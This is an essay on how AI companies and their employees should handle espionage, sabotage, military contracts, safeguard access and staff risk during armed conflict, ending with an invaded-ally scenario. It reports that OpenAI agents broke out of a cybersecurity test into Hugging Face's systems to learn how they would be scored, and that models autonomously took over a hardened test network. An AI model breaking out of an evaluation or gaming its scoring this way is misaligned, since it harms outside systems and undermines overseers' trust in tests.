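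Some of the known cases are hard to interpret. In October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a room where executives met. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The accusation alone doesn't show that a foreign government was involved. In another case, prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking Palantir staff.

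Hiring former intelligence officers is a sensible response to professional spies, but it makes it easier for a rival state to believe that an AI company is part of the US government. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the NSA, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice the CIA's deputy director. These appointments don't make either company part of the government, or make its acts those of the United States.

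### Would states sabotage each other's AI projects?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would go beyond spying on a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state with superintelligence might be able to overpower every other country, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger them all. Either way, its rivals would have a strong reason to stop the project early.

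Hendrycks and his co-authors describe increasingly aggressive steps that a rival could take. It would start with espionage, then use hackers or insiders to secretly spoil a model's training. If that failed, it could openly attack power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. They argue that because each country knows the others can do this, none can expect to race to superintelligence undisturbed. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and recommend that governments make the steps clear to each other and build data centres far from cities.

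One objection is that a government may not know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that satellite images can show buildings but not a better algorithm. A government might therefore miss a rival's breakthrough, or sabotage a project that wasn't close to one. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also object that bombing a data centre doesn't destroy what researchers know or the copies of their work they keep elsewhere, so it might risk a war for only a short delay.

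The second objection is especially strong against the later steps. A nuclear power can count on retaliation to destroy its enemy's cities, but nobody can be confident that an air strike will end a research project. The objection is weaker against quiet sabotage, which is cheaper, easier to deny and less likely to start a war. Iran's strikes on Amazon showed that a state will bomb commercial data centres, but nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop anyone from developing AI.

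The early steps matter more for employees because a rival needs people to carry them out. An insider who can copy the weights is useful to a spy, and one who can change a training run is just as useful to a saboteur. A government would probably treat a saboteur as a criminal until bombing began.

### What a $168 break-in changes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results on 1 December 2026 that make access to the models look even more important. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* describes a simulated company network that the institute's staff had hardened against attack, with no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model,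 GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did so in April.

By comparison, i-Soon allegedly charged at least $10,000 for a single email inbox. The comparison favors the models because their test was easier than a real operation. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. OpenAI's safeguards were also switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

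The last condition is also why access matters. The US Senate's contractor pilot is meant to make up for a shortage of skilled hackers. If a model can do much of a break-in for the price of a hotel room, a country is limited less by how many hackers it has and more by whether it can get a model without safeguards. OpenAI and its competitors decide who gets such access, unless a government takes over the decision or someone steals the weights.

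People are still needed to choose the target, decide whether the risk is acceptable and judge whether the stolen information is true. Keeping access to a foreign network secret for years while defenders look for it is also a different task from passing a test with no defenders. But these jobs need far fewer people than searching thousands of systems for a way in.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that they did so to learn how their test would be scored. A government could struggle to interpret such an event in a crisis. If the victim had been a Chinese cloud company during a military standoff over Taiwan, its engineers would have seen many skilled intruders coming from an American company that supplies both the Pentagon and NATO. They couldn't have told from the break-in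 whether the intruders were there to steal data, prepare an attack or find out how a test would be scored.

The break-in would probably not count legally as an act of the United States, because no official had ordered or controlled it, and it would not start an armed conflict if it caused no serious physical harm. But China's government might have to respond before it could establish either fact. It would also have reason to doubt an American claim that the break-in was an accident, since several countries' intelligence services have hidden behind volunteers and private companies for years.

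## What should AI companies and their staff decide in advance?

An AI company that waits for a war before deciding whom to help will have to decide in a hurry, as Musk did when Ukraine made an emergency request for Starlink coverage near Crimea. Deciding in peacetime gives lawyers time to read the contracts and staff time to object.

### What a company owes the two sides

Some companies think they should support their own government and its allies. In its July 2026 national security principles, OpenAI gives the United States a "distinctive role" because the company is based there, and it expects to work with US allies too. It argues that power will shift towards authoritarian states if they have advanced AI and democracies don't. Amodei took a similar view in a statement Anthropic (2026) published on 26 February, where he wrote of using AI to defend democracies and "to defeat our autocratic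 adversaries".

This is a good reason to help a democracy that has been invaded, but a weaker guide when the company's own government starts a war or an ally uses the technology against civilians. OpenAI says being an ally "is not enough on its own" and that it will also consider human rights and independent oversight. But it doesn't say which allies would not qualify, so a government can't be sure in advance that OpenAI would help it.

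Microsoft once argued for something closer to neutrality. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty in which governments would promise not to attack private companies or civilian infrastructure online. He wanted the technology industry to be a "digital Switzerland" that defended customers everywhere and did not help anyone attack. Governments never adopted the treaty, but in April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising to protect all their users and not to help governments launch cyberattacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises".

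That wording seems to leave room for helping to attack an army. The promise to protect everyone is also hard to keep in a war. Microsoft defended Ukraine's government and suspended new sales in Russia, and few of its customers would have wanted it to protect the Russian army's networks with equal care. OpenAI doesn't think the right line is between offence and defence, because the same capability can be either, depending on purpose and context. This is true of many tools, but "attack no one" is still a useful rule for an engineer, because she can usually tell whether she is locking an intruder out of her customer's network or breaking into someone else's.

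According to The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts*, in October 2023 the Red Cross sought to keep civilians out of danger by urging companies to "prevent or minimize" military use of their civilian services and to tell employees about the risks. Following this advice strictly would have done harm in Ukraine, where soldiers and civilians relied on the same satellite service. The advice also doesn't help a company choose between an invader and its victim.

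A company could combine these approaches by favouring its country's allies when choosing customers, preferring defensive work when choosing tasks, and keeping its staff out of military operations rooms whoever the customer is. It would still need a separate rule for when an ally wants help with an attack.

### Does refusing overrule an elected government?

Critics of contract limits object that voters choose the government, not the executives of an AI company, so a company shouldn't be able to veto a lawful military decision. The Pentagon made a version of this argument in its dispute with Anthropic, and OpenAI accepts much of it. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI says its role is to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and supports legislation on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

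One reply is that when a company declines to sell something, the government can still buy from a competitor, build its own system or ask the legislature to change the law. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told staff in September 2025 that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. Even OpenAI lists uses that it will refuse. The objection is weaker still when the customer is a foreign government, because its voters have no special claim on an American company.

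This reply is less convincing when the customer has no alternative. The result is close to a veto if only a few companies make a good enough model and all of them refuse, or if a company switches off a model that an army is using in an operation. A refusal before the contract begins leaves time to find another supplier. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports that Anthropic was willing to let the Pentagon end its contract and to help while the military stopped using Claude. Such an offer answers much of the objection, because the government can still do what it wants, though later.

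### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's decision to withdraw services from an Israeli intelligence unit shows how hard it can be to enforce a rule after a contract has begun. In May 2025, after employees raised concerns about the use of its technology in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people there. Its reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, but the company acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

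On 6 August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. That month, workers, former employees and local activists set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Protesters also occupied Smith's office, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

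Microsoft doesn't read customers' content in this kind of investigation, so the reviewers examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They found evidence for parts of the newspaper's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. AFSC, a Quaker group, campaigned on the issue. Its *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians* quotes one of its researchers, who called this the first known case of a technology company ending services to the Israeli military mid-contract over human rights.

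The withdrawal may not have stopped the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the *Guardian* article. *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, excerpts a newspaper report in which intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

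It is hard to say how much the staff protests achieved. Employees' concerns helped to prompt the first review, which found nothing. The second review had precise allegations to check, and Smith acknowledged that *The Guardian* had sources with information Microsoft couldn't obtain itself. The protests probably pressed the company to investigate, but the second review's findings seem to have depended on the reporters' evidence.

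Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cyber defence. In December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on how well the company checks for human rights risks. In May 2026 EFF, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. Microsoft published a final summary in June and promised to improve its checks. Activists demonstrated outside its developers' conference the same week, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*. In August organisers were still demanding that Microsoft cut ties with the Israeli military.

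### Where companies already have rules

The table covers the public policies of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as of early December 2026. "Inference" means that a recommendation follows from the law and past cases, not from published guidance.

| Decision | Public company rules | Basis for the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Services for a belligerent | Some, with exceptions or case-by-case review | Inference |
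| Separate military infrastructure | No general commitment apparent | Published by the Red Cross |
| Cutting service in a crisis | Rights to suspend or terminate, but no named decision-maker | Inference |
| Unrestricted cyber capability | Bans and vetting programmes | Inference |
| Reporting misuse by states | No general promise apparent | Inference |
| Telling staff about the danger | None apparent | Published by the Red Cross |
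| Right to decline military work | None apparent | Inference |
| Personal security and insurance | None apparent | General duty published, details inferred |
| Reserve duty | None apparent | Inference |
| Foreign nationals | Microsoft is reviewing foreign security clearances | Inference |
| Off-duty volunteering | Only the rules that bind every user | Inference |

### Services

One decision is whether to sell a belligerent anything lawful, only civilian defence, or nothing. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, is close to the first option because it permits "all lawful purposes". The Decoder wrote that this left "plenty of wiggle room". OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so changing those rules later wouldn't loosen the contract's limits. The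 deal also hurt OpenAI commercially, as users protested and Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* looks stricter. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It prohibits using Claude to develop or operate weapons software, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", or to track people for "battlefield management". But Anthropic may sign government contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities".

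Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what an exception might allow, and says the bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations remain. It also limits exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, which Anthropic's leading models passed in 2025. These terms are hard to reconcile with reports that Claude suggested targets in Iran. The military's contract may have different terms, so employees can't rely on the public pages to learn what their work supports.

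A company should define its services by task, because the same model can check a power company's code or rank targets for an air strike. It could approve civilian defence in advance and require senior approval for anything that contributes to a particular strike. The contract should also require a new review if war breaks out. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises periodic reviews that consider "evolving scope of work or intervening events". However, customers may prefer a supplier that won't reopen the contract when they need the service most.

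AI companies should decide in advance whether to separate the systems that armies use from those that civilians use. Greipl and colleagues recommend doing so as far as feasible, though they accept that it isn't always technically possible and that companies may object to the expense. Some of the work has to happen before a conflict starts. Digital separation can limit the effects of a cyberattack, but protecting civilian servers from a missile requires housing them in separate buildings.

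OpenAI doesn't say whether civilian customers share buildings with its Pentagon deployment. None of the three companies appears to promise all civilian customers that they won't share a data centre with an army. A hospital should at least be able to find out whether it would be sharing one before it signs a contract.

**Who may cut off service.** OpenAI says it could end its Pentagon contract if the department broke the terms. It also keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and can update the filters while the military is using the model. A new filter could therefore block a request during an operation even if nobody at OpenAI meant to withdraw the service. None of the three companies appears to have said publicly who would decide to end a contract or change the filters during a war.

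The Starlink case is a reason not to leave the decision to one executive. A company should name a small group in advance to make it, including a lawyer and someone who isn't responsible for sales. The group should normally give the customer notice and help it move to another supplier, but should be able to act immediately if continuing the service would assist a war crime. The drawback of notice is that a customer that is breaking the rules can use the time to move its data.

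### Models

AI companies should decide in advance who gets unrestricted cyber capability. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits malware, denial-of-service attacks and unauthorised intrusion. It allows security work "with the authorization of the system owner", which an enemy would never give, so the ordinary rules exclude offensive operations even against an army. Vetted users can apply for weaker safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow other optional programmes with extra capabilities. Amodei's February statement lists "cyber operations" among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. He didn't say whether they were defensive, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic would consider an attack on an enemy headquarters "malicious".

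OpenAI says it doesn't give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. The Pentagon has confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, won't use the service without a new agreement. That assurance doesn't clearly cover Cyber Command, which is a military command. OpenAI's principles permit offensive operations if people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and the operation doesn't facilitate war crimes. By July 2026, OpenAI had cybersecurity access agreements with eight countries, including Japan, Poland and Australia, and with EU institutions.

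Officials and experts want different things from the companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that companies releasing models such as Anthropic's Mythos must be "careful and thoughtful" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Bearman (2026, *AI-Cyber Operations*) wants the United States to take the lead in using AI for cyber operations, with safeguards that government and industry create together.

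Safety testers need an unrestricted model to find out what it can do, so a company can't withhold one from everyone. Instead, it should lift safeguards only for a named organisation, a specific task and a fixed period. Two people should have to approve each case, since a foreign government might bribe or threaten one of them. Someone outside the team should check the logs. A response team dealing with a wiper doesn't have time for these steps, so the company should vet such teams in peacetime.

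**When to report misuse by states.** Anthropic promises to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities. Its rules on hacking contain no similar promise, although it warned the victims of the Chinese group that used Claude Code in 2025. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that involves AI companies and might give them a regular way to report such cases.

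A company that finds state hackers using its model should first close their accounts and warn the victims, then tell the civilian cyber authorities, and publish technical details once the victims have repaired their systems. During a war, employees should check with a lawyer before giving an army the address of a server that enemy hackers are using, because they might lose their legal protection from attack by doing so.

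The company should also decide whether the same rule applies to hackers from its own country or an ally. The law may sometimes require it to keep quiet about them. But if it exposes only its own country's enemies, it will have trouble persuading foreign customers that it protects everyone.

### Staff

**Informed consent.** Employees should know what danger their work involves before they agree to do it. Greipl and colleagues recommend that companies teach humanitarian law to staff whose work relates to an armed conflict, and reduce the risks to them. Microsoft has promised more training, but it covers the acceptable use of its products. OpenAI sends engineers to work with the Pentagon but hasn't said publicly what it tells them about their legal position.

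Secrecy makes consent harder because a company can't describe a classified task to someone who doesn't yet have a clearance. It can still describe the type of work, such as checking code, training officers or supporting air strikes. It can also explain the legal risk and say whether the employee would have to work near the fighting.

**The right to decline.** Microsoft employees can report concerns about the company's technology anonymously through its Trusted Technology Review, and the company promises not to retaliate, but this doesn't give them a right to refuse a task. An employee should be able to decline work that might make her lose her protection from attack, without losing pay or a chance of promotion. She should also be able to change her mind later, after handing over to a colleague if she is in the middle of an incident. The company would need spare staff for this, which is expensive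 when few people have the right skills.

**Personal security and insurance.** Handala published the home addresses of Lockheed Martin engineers, so guards at the office wouldn't have helped them. A company can help all its staff remove personal details from public websites, and reserve guards and relocation for the few who face a specific threat. It should also check its insurance policies, because ordinary life and travel insurance often excludes war. An engineer who travels to a conflict needs cover for injury, capture and evacuation. Any security help for her family should continue after she leaves the company, because an enemy that has her address can still use it.

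**Reserve duty.** US law generally requires employers to release reservists for military service and take them back afterwards, so a company's main decision is how to keep the two jobs separate. An executive in Detachment 201 shouldn't do Army work on a company laptop or negotiate the company's military contracts. A company in a country with many reservists also has to plan for losing some of its security engineers in the week a war begins, when attacks on its networks are likely to increase.

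**Foreign nationals.** A Russian engineer who helps Ukraine from an American lab could face a treason charge in Russia, where her parents may still live. Keeping all Russians off such projects would reduce that risk, but it would be unfair to those who want to help and might break discrimination law. The company could instead let any employee decline the work without giving a reason, since a written explanation could reveal that the employee has relatives a foreign government could threaten.

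Employees may also hold a security clearance from a foreign government, and secrecy rules might then stop them from telling their employer what a customer is doing. In its June summary, Microsoft promised clearer guidance for staff with clearances in some countries outside the United States, but didn't describe the problem that led to this.

**Off-duty volunteering.** Anthropic's usage policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to its products, so an employee who used Claude at home to build a denial-of-service tool would violate it, as any other user would. The policy doesn't cover what she does with other software. A ban on all volunteering would be easy to understand, but it would also stop her from helping a hospital restore its computers. Some countries also limit an employer's control over lawful private activities.

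A narrower rule would prohibit attacks and bar volunteers from using company accounts, equipment, customer data or unreleased models. Unreleased models are the greatest danger because a volunteer with a powerful model that lacks safeguards might break into a military network alone. If investigators traced the intrusion to the company's servers, the targeted state might not believe that the volunteer had acted without permission.

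### An invaded ally asks for help

Suppose a country invades a democratic ally of the United States, and the ally asks an American AI company for help. No published guidance covers the whole case, so the answers in this section are inferences.

The ally first wants the laboratory's model to find and patch flaws in the software that runs its power grid. The laboratory should agree. The grid operator can authorise the work, which would satisfy Anthropic's usage policy. The work also fits OpenAI's aim of helping democracies protect critical infrastructure. Engineers can do it from home, and they would probably keep their protection from attack because they would be repairing flaws in advance.

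If the grid also powers air bases, the enemy may consider it a military objective, which makes it riskier for the engineers to fight off intruders. The laboratory should ask which parts of the grid serve the military, and leave live defence to the ally's own team where it can. It should also agree with the ally when free help ends and who pays afterwards.

A month later, the ally asks the laboratory to place an engineer in its military operations centre, where officers use the model to sort drone images. The laboratory should refuse by default. The enemy may lawfully attack the centre, and an engineer who helped choose targets there could lose her protection from attack and face trial if captured.

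The reason to send the employee is that she might notice when the model mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. If she did only that, she would have a good claim to keep her legal protection, but officers under pressure would soon ask her to find the real troop carrier too. It would be safer to train the ally's soldiers somewhere else and let them call a support desk about faults. However, help would arrive more slowly, and a mistake she would have caught might kill someone.

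Finally, the ally asks the laboratory to lift the model's safeguards so that the ally's cyber unit can disable the railways that supply the invading army. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits disrupting transport systems, and its published exceptions don't clearly allow the operation. OpenAI's principles could permit it. Under humanitarian law, the ally may attack a railway that carries troops and ammunition, but it has to consider the passengers and hospitals that depend on the same line.

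The laboratory would have to choose between running the model itself and giving the ally a copy. If it runs the model, it can keep logs and stop the service, but the data centre may become a military objective. If it gives the ally a copy, the ally can run it on its own bases, but the laboratory can't take the model back, and the invader might steal it.

The laboratory shouldn't take this step without its own government's written approval. That government is better placed to judge whether the invader would retaliate, and it answers to voters if the judgement is wrong. Even with approval, the laboratory should be free to refuse. If it agrees, it should allow access only for military objectives and for a fixed period, use servers not shared with civilian customers, and leave the operations to the ally's soldiers.

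Without that approval, the laboratory should say no. If it refuses and the trains keep running, people could die, and the invader's hackers may have no such limits on their own tools. The ally could still use a model that anyone can download, such as Qwen, though it might be less capable. The laboratory would then have no say over which railway the ally attacked.
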